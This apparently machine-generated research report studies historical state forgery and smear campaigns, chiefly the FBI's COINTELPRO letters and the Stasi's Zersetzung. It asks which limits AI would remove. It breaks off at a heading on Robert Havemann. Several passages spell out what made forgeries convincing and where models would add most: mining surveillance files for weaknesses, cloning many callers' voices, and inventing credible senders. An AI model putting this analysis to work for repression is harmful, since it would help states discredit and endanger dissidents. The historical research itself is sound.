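# State forgery campaigns against dissidents and what they predict about AI-enabled repression

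## Forgery, smears and the limits that may hold them back

In a state forgery campaign, a government agency covertly makes false letters, photographs, recordings or computer files and uses them against its critics. Between 1956 and 1971 the FBI sent anonymous letters to activists' spouses under COINTELPRO, its covert programmes to disrupt domestic political groups. The East German secret police worked to split opposition circles from within, and services in Poland and the Soviet Union forged material for the general public. More recently, intruders have planted files on activists' computers, and police units have run fake social media accounts against exiles.

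Generative models, the AI systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request, now do in seconds some of the work that these services gave to trained staff. How much this helps a repressive state depends on what limited the older campaigns. It helps a great deal if a service had too few writers, but little if the writers were waiting for permission or for a usable fact about the target.

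### Terms

A forgery is material made to look as if someone else produced it, or as if it records something that did not happen. The FBI forged letters from "A Black Parent" to a mayor and two newspapers, protesting against a school's subscription to the Black Panther newspaper. The episode appears in the US Senate's *COINTELPRO* (1976), a staff report from the committee that investigated the American intelligence agencies.

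A smear is an effort to discredit a person with false, true or mixed material, and it may not involve forgery. According to the same Senate report, the FBI learned from electronic surveillance that a civil rights leader would attend a reception at the Soviet Mission to the United Nations. It arranged for news photographers to be there, and they took genuine pictures of him going in.

Compromising material is real private material that a service collects to discredit or blackmail someone. FBI headquarters, for example, directed field offices to gather information on the personal lives of their targets. The Russian word *kompromat* is broader and also covers forged material. Planted evidence is forged material that someone places where investigators will find it and treat it as the target's own, such as a letter about an assassination plot that a hacker copies onto an activist's laptop shortly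 before the police seize it.

A smear can include a forgery. *How AI is Powering Transnational Repression* (Harrison and Wisniak, 2026) describes how, in 2025, actors with links to the Chinese state reportedly circulated a deepfake, an AI-made video of a real person, to discredit the Uyghur campaigner Rushan Abbas. A forgery can also have true contents. In 1965 the CIA arranged for the publication of *The Penkovsky Papers*, the memoirs of a Soviet colonel who had spied for the West. The CIA falsified the cover story but none of the content, according to *War by Other Means*, The American Scholar's review of the historian Thomas Rid's book on covert operations.

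### Who has to believe it

Some forgeries are sent directly to the target. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement who reported that operators had posed as US immigration officials and warned a dissident that their public statements broke the law. Targets know what they have done, so a false account of their own conduct will not fool them, but someone posing as an official or a friend might.

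Other forgeries go to people around the target, such as a spouse, comrades or an employer. These people know the target well and will notice a wrong detail, but they may also act on a suspicion that no journalist would print. Members of the general public know far less about the target and check less, but a forger has to get their attention first. The user in OpenAI's account described a forgery meant for the public, a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for Jie Lijian, a dissident who was alive.

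A court has rules of evidence, an opposing side and sometimes an expert who can examine the file. But researchers have warned that deepfakes may make court evidence less reliable, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on AI risks. Guilty parties could also benefit by dismissing true evidence as fake because fakes are known to be common, an advantage called the liar's dividend.

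The last audience is a platform's moderators, the staff and software that decide which accounts to restrict or remove. They have never met the target and handle reports in bulk. The ChatGPT user quoted a Chinese security official who said that operators had forged papers from a US county court and presented them to a social media company, hoping for a takedown. The official said the attempt had not been completed but showed potential.

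### Three candidate limits

A limit, or bottleneck, is a resource whose scarcity made operations fewer or less effective. Skilled labour is the obvious candidate, meaning the writers, linguists, technicians and case officers an operation needs. According to *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of how readily AI models can be co-opted for state propaganda, the cost and speed of producing content manually constrained past operations, which needed large budgets and staffs. That claim is about propaganda for mass audiences and may not apply to material aimed at a few people, since a competent officer can write a poison-pen letter to one household in an afternoon.

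A forgery is plausible in form if it looks, sounds or reads like the real thing, and plausible in content if it fits the facts its readers already know, including private ones. Suppose a security service forges a letter from one member of a dissident group to another. Form covers the handwriting, paper, spelling and sign-off. Content covers whether the letter names the right cousin and whether its supposed author was in town on the date at the top. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) draws a similar line between realism and "fit", the match with a target's language, norms and expectations. A model can pick up a person's style from a few samples, which covers form and some of the fit, but it cannot supply the cousin's name unless someone has collected it through informers, intercepted mail or a hacked account.

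Distribution means both reaching the people whose belief matters and doing so through a source they find credible. When Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a covert Twitter operation in 2016, one per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout, according to *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025). Credibility is a separate requirement. The Senate staff observed that people can dismiss an anonymous letter as the work of a crank, while an employer pays attention when the local FBI agent calls someone a subversive.

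Experts disagree about how much distribution limits manipulation campaigns. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded no consensus on whether more realistic fakes in greater volume would make such campaigns more effective. The 2026 edition adds that distributing content often costs more than generating it. Both statements concern large campaigns. A forged letter to one spouse needs only a stamp, so the only obstacle is whether the spouse believes the sender.

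AI may loosen this limit as well. *IO Factory* (2026), a simulation of AI-enabled influence campaigns, describes "cyborg propaganda", in which real people's accounts publish AI content that a central organiser has shaped. The organiser benefits from the trust that those people's friends already have in them.

### What current models produce

Models now write fluent text in dozens of languages, make realistic images and video of real people, and clone voices. In studies cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people mistook text from GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, for human writing 77 per cent of the time after a five-minute conversation. Listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker in 80 per cent of cases, though clips that combined video, audio and text were easier to spot. Agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps, can run groups of fake accounts that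 keep lasting identities and adapt to replies. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) points out that open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, work without a provider's refusal rules or usage logs. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which looks at Mali and Ethiopia, suggests that gaps in languages and training data may still hold back fully autonomous campaigns.

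### Why removing one limit may change nothing

Development economists use the term "binding constraint" for the input whose shortage holds back the rest. Schooling is a large example. Santos and Hani recount in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* that average schooling in the developing world rose from two years in 1950 to seven in 2010, yet the income gap with rich countries widened. Ghana came close to French levels of schooling while its income per head stagnated, whereas Thailand boomed after adding less schooling. This is partly because many schools taught very little, so years in class overstated skills. A count of forged letters can similarly overstate their effect, since it includes letters that nobody believed.

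Suppose a police unit sends forged letters to the associates of dissidents. The numbers here are invented. The unit can draft 40 letters a month, it knows usable private facts about 12 targets, and its superiors permit 6 operations. Each operation needs one letter, one target the unit has usable facts about, and one permission. Monthly output is the smallest of the three numbers, min(40, 12, 6) = 6, so the unit could draft 34 more letters than it can use.

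| Change (all figures invented) | Letters it can draft | Targets with usable facts | Permissions | Operations a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 40 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Drafting ten times faster | 400 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Five times as many known targets | 40 | 60 | 6 | 6 |
| Permission for 20 operations | 40 | 12 | 20 | 12 |
| 60 known targets and 60 permissions | 40 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| The same, with drafting ten times faster | 400 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

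Faster drafting makes no difference to this unit until both of the other numbers exceed 40. Permission was also a limit, though not one of the three candidates, because FBI headquarters had to approve every COINTELPRO action.

The arithmetic treats the three inputs as fixed and separate, but in a real unit they could change and affect one another. Officers who no longer draft letters can recruit informers. A model can extract private facts from a stolen mailbox, which raises the 12. Superiors may approve more operations once each requires almost no resources. A unit with 400 drafts can also send only the best six, which increases the effect without increasing the count. An office that never had a writer starts from zero drafts, so a model makes operations possible there.

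Automated surveillance offers a parallel. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) imagine a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats to the regime. At 99 per cent accuracy, it wrongly flags about ten thousand innocent people. If humans must check each alert, the labour shortage moves from watching people to checking alerts, which pile up, and most of the speed gained from automation is lost.

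To find a binding constraint, the Growth Lab, the Harvard group that developed the economists' method, looks first at price, because the constraining input is usually in short supply and therefore expensive. Secret police files contain few prices, but they do contain other signs of scarcity, such as delays, complaints to headquarters, rewards for scarce skills and requests for more of an input. Finished forgeries that were never used are good evidence that drafting was not the limit. It is better evidence to see what happened when an input increased. If a service gained translators but mounted no more operations, it had not been short of translators. Santos and Hani stress that whether an input is the constraint depends on the other inputs, so a finding holds for a particular unit at a particular time, and one about letters to spouses is weak evidence about forged newspapers.

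### Weaknesses of the record

The historical record over-represents operations that were exposed. COINTELPRO ended in 1971 under the threat of public exposure, after burglars had taken files from an FBI office. Other cases surfaced because a government fell, an operator was careless or an inquiry had legal powers. Researchers can't study a successful forgery that stayed secret, such as a letter the family still thinks a neighbour sent. This bias probably makes forgers look clumsier than they were, and so overstates how much the need for plausibility limited them.

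The bias also varies with the audience. Researchers can find the posts from a public campaign years later, but a letter to a spouse leaves only one sheet of paper. AI companies see only what people type into their own products, so they would miss the teams that, according to the user in OpenAI's account, ran open-weight models on their own machines. Harrison and Wisniak note that exiled communities often face serious risks when they report abuse, which gives targets a reason to stay silent.

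Security services exaggerate their successes. The FBI told its field offices to claim credit for a result when they were unsure whether their action had caused it, and agents who reported good results often received commendations. Anastasopoulos and Lian find the same pressure in Chinese surveillance, where local officials produce the figures their superiors want and vendors overstate what their systems can do. An operation's opponents can also exaggerate its success. According to the Internet Governance Project's *A Review of Thomas Rid's Active Measures* (2020), Rid judged the Internet Research Agency's trolling very weak and thought that House Democrats turned it into a success story when they published its Facebook advertisements.

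Wanless (2020) observes in *On Disinformation* that an operation's effects are hard to trace even when it is fully exposed. A marriage that broke up after an anonymous letter might have broken up anyway. The simulation in *IO Factory* measures effects by running the same artificial population with and without the operators. Archives don't allow that comparison, because they record only what happened. Low engagement doesn't always mean that a campaign failed, either. OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*, a company newsletter, argues that likes and retweets are the wrong measure for Chinese operations that combine online manipulation with offline coercion. This is a fair point about campaigns meant to frighten one person, but it is less convincing for campaigns that were meant to change public opinion and drew no readers.

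The same questions apply to a Senate inquiry, a police archive, a forensic report on a laptop and a dissident's own account:

- Whom did the forger need to convince, and what did those people already know about the target?
- What ran short: staff, private facts, a channel that people trusted, permission, or something else? Which delays, refusals or unused drafts show it?
- If the forgery failed, did its form give it away, or its content?
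- Who made the record, what did they stand to gain from it, and which operations would never have entered it?
- What connects the operation to the effect that someone reported?
- Would a current generative model have supplied the thing that ran short?

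## The FBI's forged letters, from a Senate inquiry

COINTELPRO left an unusually full record because a US Senate committee with legal powers examined the files while the agents who wrote them could still answer questions. The committee, known as the Church Committee after its chairman, Frank Church, published its reports in April 1976. For the COINTELPRO report, its staff studied more than 20,000 pages of FBI documents, took depositions from many of the agents involved and interviewed several of their targets. They could often trace a letter from the field office that suggested it, through headquarters, to the result that the office later claimed.

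### What the staff counted

Agents proposed 3,247 actions between 1956 and 1971, and headquarters approved 2,370 (73 per cent). The Communist Party was the target of 1,388. The other programmes covered the Socialist Workers Party, the Ku Klux Klan and similar groups, Black organisations from the Black Panther Party to Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference, and the student and anti-war movements the Bureau called the New Left.

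| Purpose or method | Share of approved actions |
|---|---|
| Setting members or groups against each other | about 28% |
| Making and spreading propaganda | about the same |
| Using police, courts, tax officials and other authorities against targets | 9% |
| Telling organisations about supposed communists in their ranks | about 4% |
| Contacting employers | 3% |
| Anonymous letters to spouses | about 1% |

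Many of these actions involved no forgery. Agents mailed real newspaper articles anonymously or tipped off the police about a target's minor offences. The shares are also approximate, since the staff calculated them from summaries the Bureau had prepared for an earlier Justice Department review. The totals are too low because the FBI kept its operations against King in its investigative files, outside COINTELPRO, and a later search of field offices found five more operations that the Justice Department had not known about.

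Field offices usually had to report tangible results every ninety days. They had orders to claim credit when in doubt, and George Moore, who headed the section that ran the programmes against the Klan and Black groups, testified that inspectors expected a programme to produce results. Even so, the offices reported results for only 527 actions, or 22 per cent. Some of these results were minor. In one case, anonymous calls to three newspapers led a Midwestern university to cancel a lecture, but a court overruled the university and the lecture went ahead. Headquarters still commended the field office, because the sponsors had paid for lawyers and received bad publicity.

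Offices were under so much pressure to find results that one reporting none had probably seen none. But it could have missed some, because the Bureau learned of its effects mainly through informants and wiretaps. If a couple quarrelled over a letter and told nobody, the office that sent it would never have known.

### One letter, from proposal to result

ACTION was a biracial civil rights group in St Louis that had split from the local chapter of the Congress of Racial Equality. One of its officers, a woman, also helped lead the local branch of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. Two informants told the FBI's St Louis office that her husband had been asking suspicious questions about her relations with Black men in ACTION. The informants did not know whether his suspicions were justified.

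In a memorandum of 30 January 1970, the St Louis office proposed an anonymous letter to the husband that would seem to confirm his fears. It hoped the resulting "marital tempest" would deprive each organisation of a leader. The proposal went to headquarters in Washington, where a supervisor made a recommendation and passed it up. Only officials ranked assistant director or higher could approve it, and often one of the Bureau's top three men made the decision. The agent who supervised the New Left programme told US Senate staff that his test for such letters was "is it worth it?", and that he wanted to know who the couple were and what disruption the Bureau would gain if they separated.

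Headquarters agreed, and agents wrote the letter in black ink and mailed it. On 17 June the St Louis office reported a "tangible result", saying that the couple had recently separated after a series of arguments. It said the letter was probably not the only cause but had "contributed very strongly". The office's only evidence was that the separation came after the letter, and the husband had been suspicious before the letter arrived.

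An agent with a pen could have written the letter in an hour, without special paper or technical skill. The valuable part was knowing that this man already doubted his wife, which the FBI learned from informants close enough to hear what he was asking.

### Writing in other people's voices

Most of the letters had an invented author, and the agents matched the writing to that person. In 1966 the Richmond office wrote to the wife of a Klan leader as "A God-fearing klanswoman" and accused her husband of adultery. The letter was to be typed "on plain paper in an amateurish fashion". In St Louis, agents wrote to the wife of a Black Liberators leader, copying what they took to be the spelling and handwriting of an average member of the group. Other agents posed as Panthers, students, taxpayers and parents. Many of the letters written in the voice of Black radicals now read like a white policeman's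 parody, full of slang and misspellings.

The FBI often wrote crudely as part of the disguise, since real poison-pen letters are seldom well written. The Klan letter was persuasive because of its details, which included a new refrigerator, washer and dryer in a house that had been threadbare a year before, three cars and a truck, and the first name and street of the supposed mistress. In the cases that the US Senate staff described, no reader is recorded as exposing a letter because of its prose. But the Bureau would not always have heard about it. If a reader laughed and threw the letter away, the files would have shown only an action without a result.

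This work took agents little time. From August 1956 to April 1971, headquarters approved about three actions a week for the whole country. The programme against Black organisations ran in 41 field offices for most of its duration, and headquarters authorised 293 actions under it in less than four years, or roughly seven per office. The Newark office kept one letter from its typing pool because of its obscene language, which suggests that typists handled the rest as ordinary office work.

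FBI headquarters wanted more from its field offices than it was getting. In May 1968 it told every office to collect evidence of immorality in the New Left, warning that the material would not be easy to obtain, and in October it rebuked them for not finding enough. In November it ordered offices with local Panther chapters to submit "imaginative and hard-hitting" measures every two weeks. These demands are evidence that the FBI was short of usable private information and of ideas for exploiting it.

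A generative model would take over writing the letters, which already took little effort. It would also write them better, because it could copy a real member's style from a few genuine letters instead of relying on an agent's idea of how members wrote. The greater gain might come earlier, in choosing what to exploit. An officer could give a model a target's whole file, ask which quarrels, debts or jealousies might be worth using, and so produce the proposals that headquarters kept asking for.

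### Letters to people with money or authority

The Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, or SNCC, was a Black civil rights organisation that sought grants from churches. In 1970 the FBI learned that SNCC had asked the Episcopal Church to pay for a "liberation school". The FBI's New York office sent the Church two letters, some time apart, that appeared to come from local businessmen. Each supposed businessman claimed that SNCC had invited him to submit false orders for school supplies and share the money once the Church had paid. When SNCC asked the Interreligious Foundation for Community Organizing to fund a farming project, the FBI sent similar letters about kickbacks on farm equipment and real estate.

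These letters fitted what their readers already knew. A church official could see from the grant application that it involved school supplies, and he had no reason to connect a local businessman with the FBI. To check the story, he would have had to find the businessman or confront SNCC. The US Senate staff did not record what either funder decided.

A recipient could also believe a forged letter and do nothing. In January 1970 the San Diego office wrote to two Union Carbide executives as "T. F. Ellis", an indignant investor, about a production manager who gave money to the Panthers. The Church Committee's *The FBI's Covert Action Program to Destroy the Black Panther Party* includes the vice-president's reply that the company did not involve itself in employees' personal affairs unless those affairs affected their work. Nothing suggests he doubted that Ellis existed, so a better-written letter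 would not have changed the outcome.

Pressure from several supposed parishioners may have had more effect. In San Diego a priest, Frank Curran, let the Panthers serve free breakfasts to children in his church. The FBI sent his bishop an anonymous letter, then asked headquarters for permission to make three telephone calls posing as angry parishioners, one of whom would threaten to stop giving money. The diocese transferred Curran shortly afterwards, although the files do not show why. An agent making those calls would have had to change his voice and story each time. A voice model could imitate thirty callers, and a bishop's office would find that many complaints harder to ignore.

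### Rival groups and false informers

In December 1968 the Chicago Panthers and the Blackstone Rangers, a heavily armed street gang, discussed joining forces, but informants reported that the talks went badly. In January 1969 the FBI's Chicago office proposed an anonymous letter to the Rangers' leader, Jeff Fort, from "a black brother you don't know", claiming that the Panthers had "a hit out for you". The stated purpose was to make Fort take revenge on the Panther leadership. The office also considered writing to the Panthers about a Ranger plot, but decided against it because it thought the Panthers were less likely to respond with violence.

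The FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, approved the letter on 30 January. By then the two groups had threatened each other, which made the invented plot believable. On 16 January the Panther leader Fred Hampton had told a public meeting that Fort had threatened to shoot him. The Church Committee found no evidence linking the letter to later clashes.

Agents also used what Panthers called a "snitch jacket", a false accusation that a member was informing for the police. The most plausible accusations gave a false explanation for a real event. In one case the FBI learned from electronic surveillance of the Panthers where a fugitive was hiding, and arrested him. It then wrote to his half-brother that a named Panther leader had sold the fugitive out for money. In North Carolina the FBI used a genuine newspaper photograph of a Panther talking to a policeman and added only a handwritten note, supposedly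 from a woman in the party who agents knew disliked the Panther.

Sometimes the FBI spread suspicion by word of mouth alone. A San Diego man who advised people on avoiding the draft happened to be near two draft resisters shortly before their arrests. A real informant remarked at a meeting that this was "strange", and the field office reported that the man's colleagues had completely ostracised him. In another San Diego operation, agents made anonymous calls to Panther leaders naming members as police agents, while informants spread the same rumour in person. The Panthers accused three members, and one fled the city in fear for his life.

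Headquarters knew that such accusations could get people killed, because one of its own documents stated that the Panthers had murdered two members they suspected of informing. In February 1971 it refused to let the Cincinnati office label an imprisoned Panther an informer because he might die. A month later it approved two similar proposals from other offices. Moore testified that as far as he knew, nobody had died because of the technique. Asked whether that was luck or planning, he said it "just happened that way".

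Field offices listed at least four assaults among the results of their actions, two of them on women. San Diego claimed three:

- In April 1969 members of the US Organization, a Black nationalist group in a violent feud with the Panthers, broke into a Panther meeting and roughed up a woman. The FBI had recently mailed out cartoons mocking the Panthers and disguised them as the rival group's work.
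- Later that year the FBI sent the US Organization's leader a critical article from the Panther newspaper, with a letter forged in the name of a San Diego member that suggested reprisals. The field office reported that his followers then assaulted a person selling the paper.
- Police raided the Panthers' San Diego headquarters after a Bureau tip about "sex orgies", using old traffic warrants to get in. Other members then severely beat the woman who had admitted the officers.
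- In New Haven an informant joined a heated argument and took sides to make it worse. He left when members began hitting each other.

Only two of these operations involved forgery, the cartoons and the letter about the newspaper article, and the article was genuine. The raid followed a tip to the police, and the informant in New Haven only talked. It is doubtful that the cartoons succeeded, because the forgers sent them to the Panthers and the attackers came from the other side. The agent in charge of the San Diego office argued that the cartoons had convinced the Panthers an attack was coming and so caused a confrontation in a park on the same day.

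The timing of the FBI's cartoons is still damning, because the two groups had been trying to settle their differences. On 27 March the office learned that the local Panther leader had promised not to hold a grudge over the killing of two Panthers in Los Angeles. The same day, it asked headquarters for permission to send three more cartoons. A US Organization member killed another Panther in May. The Church Committee could not trace any particular killing to an FBI action, but it established that officials wanted the violence and took pride in it.

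### The tape sent to Martin Luther King

On 21 November 1964, after tapping King's telephones for more than a year, the FBI sent him a parcel containing a tape and an unsigned letter. The writer posed as a Black American and called King a fraud and a liability to "all of us Negroes". The letter said there was only one thing left for him to do and gave him 34 days to do it. Readers have generally taken this to mean suicide. In *The FBI and Martin Luther King, Jr*, the historian Garrow attributes the letter to one of the Bureau's highest officials and describes the tape as a selection of highlights from its recordings. According to Garrow (2019), the Bureau believed that King's affairs left him open to blackmail even before it tapped his home in Atlanta, and the wiretap soon picked up calls that confirmed its expectations. Agents also hid microphones in hotel rooms.

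In this report's terms, the tape was compromising material and the letter that came with it was a forgery. According to the history blog Student Activism (2011), the deadline had passed by the time King opened the parcel, and after listening to the tape he quickly concluded that only the FBI could have sent it. Few others could have collected such recordings, so including the tape exposed the author the letter was meant to hide. Any private fact that only a few people could know makes a forgery more convincing but also narrows the list of suspects.

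King's suspicion was correct. Senate investigators found a draft of the letter in the files of William Sullivan, who ran the FBI's domestic intelligence work. According to Snopes' *Did the FBI Send MLK a Letter Telling Him To Kill Himself?*, Sullivan claimed someone had planted it there. He admitted to the Senate that he had been involved in the plan, though he wrote in a 1979 book that he had known about the tape but not the letter.

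Voice cloning would let a service make such a tape without a microphone in the room. A cloned tape would have had much less force against King himself, because he would have known that the events on it had not happened, though he could still have feared what others would believe. A fabricated recording is more useful for deceiving a wife, a congregation or a newspaper than for threatening the person whose voice it imitates, and it works best if listeners already suspect something.

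### Newton and Cleaver

The FBI's most sustained letter campaign set two Panther leaders, Huey Newton and Eldridge Cleaver, against each other. Newton was in prison in California until August 1970, and Cleaver was in exile in Algeria. In March 1970 the FBI sent Cleaver an anonymous letter claiming that leaders in California were undercutting him. Cleaver guessed that Connie Matthews, who represented the party in Scandinavia, had written it, and he expelled three of the party's international representatives.

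The FBI then used his guess and wrote a second letter as Matthews, this time telling David Hilliard, the party's chief of staff in Oakland, that Cleaver had "tripped out". Headquarters told its attaché in Paris to hold the letter until Matthews was in the city or had just left, so that the postmark would fit her movements. In May a Panther official took copies to Algiers, where the exiles compared them with the first letter. Some Panthers suspected the FBI or the CIA, while others blamed party members in Paris.

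The campaign continued despite their doubts. In December the Los Angeles office pointed out that the Bureau could exploit the distance and lack of personal contact between Cleaver and Newton. Field offices wrote to both men, posing as a white revolutionary, a Columbia student, a member of Students for a Democratic Society, and Puerto Rican allies in Chicago, all complaining about a failed Panther convention. On 2 February 1971 headquarters gave 29 offices eight days to propose ways to disrupt local chapters and turn them against the national leadership.

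The more damaging letters used information from wiretaps. The FBI sent Newton's brother Melvin a letter warning of a murder plot by Cleaver's followers, and it was so specific that Melvin thought an insider must have written it. The Bureau was tapping Newton's telephone and the party's. After a forged letter in Matthews's name prompted Cleaver to call Newton, agents recorded the call and used private details from it in another letter to Cleaver, signed with the name of the party's newspaper editor, Elbert Howard.

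On 26 February Cleaver criticised the party's expulsions on television, and Newton expelled him and the whole Algiers section. A month later FBI headquarters said the differences between the two men appeared "irreconcilable" and told its offices to find new targets. Cleaver's wife, Kathleen, later testified to the Church Committee that she and her colleagues did not know whom to believe. The letters could therefore do harm even when readers suspected a forgery, because each recipient still had to decide which comrade might have written them.

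It is uncertain how much of the split the FBI caused. Newton was already disciplining senior members, the party was short of money, and the two men disagreed about how to run it. In January, FBI headquarters attributed Newton's behaviour only partly to its own projects. Moore told US Senate staff that "maybe we just gave it a nudge", though he was speaking of the Black nationalist programme generally.

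A generative model would have helped this operation more than any of the others. The FBI needed dozens of letters at short notice that seemed to come from different people with different politics, and a model can keep many such voices consistent for months. A model could also have searched the wiretap transcripts for remarks to use. But the campaign would still have depended on the wiretaps and on two leaders who could not easily meet and compare stories. Today Newton and Cleaver could talk by video call, unless a forger used a deepfake to impersonate one of them.

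### A rumour for a columnist

To reach a broad audience, the Bureau usually relied on the reputation of others, such as newspaper columnists. In 1970 it wrote anonymously to a Hollywood gossip columnist that a well-known actress was pregnant after an affair with a Panther, and the columnist used the story. The Church Committee did not name the actress, Jean Seberg, who had given the Panthers money. Its staff wrote that the FBI had learned of the pregnancy but did not say whether anyone had checked who the father was. In June 1970, FBI headquarters approved a letter to another columnist about Jane Fonda's appearance at a Panther fund-raiser.

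Each letter only had to interest one columnist enough to print the rumour. Any readers who believed it did so because it appeared in a column they knew. The FBI used the same approach on a larger scale by keeping a list of friendly journalists. It secretly supplied material for a Miami television documentary on the Nation of Islam, a Black religious movement, and the programme reached an estimated 200,000 people. It also checked reporters' backgrounds before giving them anything, and once refused to leak a story to the *Boston Globe* because the paper had criticised the Bureau.

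An AI model can write the tip but cannot make a columnist print it. A forger today might not need the columnist, because a model can also create accounts that look like independent gossip. But those accounts would have to win an audience, which the columnist already had in 1970.

### Permission and fear of exposure

Headquarters turned down about a quarter of the proposals it received. That figure understates the effect of requiring approval, because agents had little reason to propose what they expected their superiors to refuse. But headquarters also spent much of the late 1960s demanding more proposals, so the requirement restricted the kind of action more than the number. It also slowed everything down.

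Headquarters refused proposals mainly to avoid "embarrassment to the Bureau", which meant public criticism or any sign that would reveal the Bureau's interest to a target. To prevent this, agents bought ordinary stationery for anonymous letters and used journalists only if they were sure to keep quiet. In 1970 the Los Angeles office wanted to write to Hilliard, posing as a hired killer with a contract on Newton's life. Headquarters praised the effort but refused, because the threat might break extortion law and later embarrass the Bureau. The Church Committee found no concern at headquarters that the letter might cause violence.

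A successful forgery could also create the risk of being caught. In 1967 the FBI wrote to Klan members in the name of a secret Klan disciplinary committee, dismissing the group's leader in North Carolina and suspending its national head, Robert Shelton. Shelton complained to a postal inspector and to the FBI, whose agents told him that the matter was outside their jurisdiction. The Bureau held back a planned second letter while one of its agents went to the Post Office in Washington to find out whether there would be an investigation. It returned to the plan once the danger had passed, then dropped it in favour of setting up a rival Klan group. The FBI delayed the operation for those weeks because it was afraid of being caught, not because it lacked writing skill or information.

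Fear of exposure also ended the programme. FBI headquarters closed COINTELPRO seven weeks after the burglary of the bureau's office in Media, Pennsylvania, citing security. It left room for exceptional cases, and US Senate staff found three similar operations that took place after the closure.

A model cannot grant permission, but it could change how officials judge the risk of exposure. Fewer typists, supervisors and field offices would need to know about an operation, so fewer people could leak it. But a model run by an outside company leaves records that the company can read, and a security service that makes many more forgeries gives investigators more to compare. Where no court or newspaper can embarrass the service, the risk of exposure may barely restrain it, and the FBI's caution would be a poor guide to what it would do with better tools.

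### Private facts and a source people credit

The programmes had different numbers of informants, so comparing them gives a rough test of how much private information mattered. Moore thought the Klan programme was one of the most effective he had seen the Bureau run, and believed it did better than the programme against Black groups because the FBI had more informants in the Klan. The programme against Black groups began at about the same time as the intelligence work it depended on, so its agents had to catch up. Nobody the US Senate staff questioned thought the New Left programme was generally effective, partly because its targets were so loosely defined. These were the agents' own judgements, and the agents may have overrated the work they were proudest of, but all the programmes could use the same letter-writing methods and differed in how much the FBI knew.

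The East German secret police also relied heavily on informers for private facts. By the end, FBI headquarters held more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files, each usually covering more than one person or group, according to the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976). An AI model could search all of these files for weaknesses, which agents could not have done. This would allow new operations, based on old surveillance, against people whom nobody had thought worth an agent's time. The model could not supply facts that no informant, wiretap or stolen letter had captured, such as a suspicion that a husband had mentioned only to friends.

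Agents also had to weigh secrecy against credibility, since an anonymous letter hid the Bureau's role but carried less weight than a visit from an agent. A trusted intermediary could give the FBI both. An Urban League employee lost their job, without any forged letter, after the Bureau spoke to a confidential source in a foundation that funded the organisation. In Mississippi, agents openly interviewed a Black activist's landlords and told them about his past, and three of them asked him to leave.

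A service without such contacts can instead forge a trustworthy sender, as the FBI did in the SNCC letters with imaginary businessmen. An AI model can add a plausible website, a voice on the telephone and months of earlier correspondence, which would make an invented businessman much harder to dismiss. Police have less need of this at home, where they can send a real officer to a dissident's landlord. It matters more for a state pursuing critics abroad, where its officers have no authority and an employer may have no reason to listen to them.

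## East German measures against dissidents, from the secret police's files

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, often had informers among the friends and colleagues of the people it wanted to discredit. It could therefore send someone a target's husband knew instead of mailing him an anonymous letter, as the FBI did. Its officers wrote plans that listed the intended actions, who was responsible and the deadlines, and many of these plans survived the fall of the regime in 1989. The officers were writing for their superiors, so they were frank about their aims. The plans show what the officers intended, but it is harder to establish what happened next.

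### The move away from open repression

Between 1950 and 1960 the East German state jailed many of its opponents, including at least 140 pastors. The Stasi also kidnapped former officers who had fled to the West, and the state later executed them as traitors, according to notes in the Stasi-Mediathek, the online archive of Stasi documents.

After Erich Honecker took over the ruling party in 1971, the government cared more about its reputation abroad. Putting well-known critics on trial damaged that reputation, so the Stasi looked for ways to stop people without arresting them. It called these methods Zersetzung, or "decomposition". Officers tried to split groups, isolate individuals and destroy their confidence while hiding the state's role. The writer Jürgen Fuchs, whom the Stasi arrested in 1976, called this "quiet terror". Most of the targets were independent peace, environmental and human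 rights groups, active Christians and people who had applied to leave the country.

### What Directive 1/76 prescribed

In 1976 the minister for state security, Erich Mielke, set out the rules for operational cases in Directive 1/76. An operational case was a registered file on a person or group the Stasi suspected of a political offence. The officer in charge made enquiries about the target's family, friends and colleagues. He could then propose a prosecution, try to recruit the target as an informer, begin Zersetzung or drop the case.

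Before starting Zersetzung, the officer had to search the file for something to work on, such as a quarrel within the group or compromising material. He then wrote a plan with a precise aim and sent it to the head of his main department or district office for approval. Plans against prominent people or against targets in the West went to Mielke or a deputy. While the plan was under way, informers had to watch its effects and officers had to record them. The text in the Stasi-Mediathek lists five proven methods:

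- informers who pose as couriers, as confidants of a group's leader or as representatives of some organisation in the West
- anonymous or pseudonymous letters, telegrams and telephone calls, and compromising photographs of real or staged meetings
- rumours about particular members of a group
- deliberate indiscretions, or pretended leaks about the Stasi's own operations
- summonses to government offices, for believable or unbelievable reasons.

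Only the second item clearly requires a forger. A summons needs no forgery, because the office and the appointment are real. An unbelievable reason for the summons could even work better, since the target's friends would wonder what the meeting was really about.

The directive also required smears to be plausible. Officers were to mix true, checkable details with false ones that were credible and that nobody could disprove. A section on combined operations, also in the Stasi-Mediathek, required officers to have verified information before they began. Any situation they staged had to be based on real circumstances and stand up to checking, and they were to avoid using the same scheme twice.

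Officers could study these techniques at the Stasi's college in Potsdam, which taught "operative psychology", the use of psychology to steer informers and undermine targets. In a diploma thesis for the college, Pechmann (1986) warned that there was no recipe for Zersetzung, because each measure depended on the material in the file, the situation and the target's personality.

### The plans against Robert Havemann

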